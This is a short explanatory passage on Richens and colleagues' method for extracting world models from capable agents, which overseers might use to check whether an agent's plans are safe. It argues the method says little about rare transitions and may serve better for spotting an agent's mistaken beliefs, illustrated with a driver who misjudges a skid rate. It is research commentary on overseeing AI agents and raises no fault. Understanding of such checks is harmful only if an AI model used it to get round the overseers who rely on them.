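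Richens and colleagues hope that overseers will extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. But the method is least informative about rare transitions, which matter most for such a check. It could be more useful for finding an agent's mistakes. If an agent chooses consistently by its own model, the method recovers that model within the same error bound, even if the model is wrong. A driver who believed that the car skids on 1% of passes would switch at 1 instead of 10. An overseer could tell from those choices that the driver was wrong and correct him before he took the bend too fast, but only if the overseer knew the true rate.
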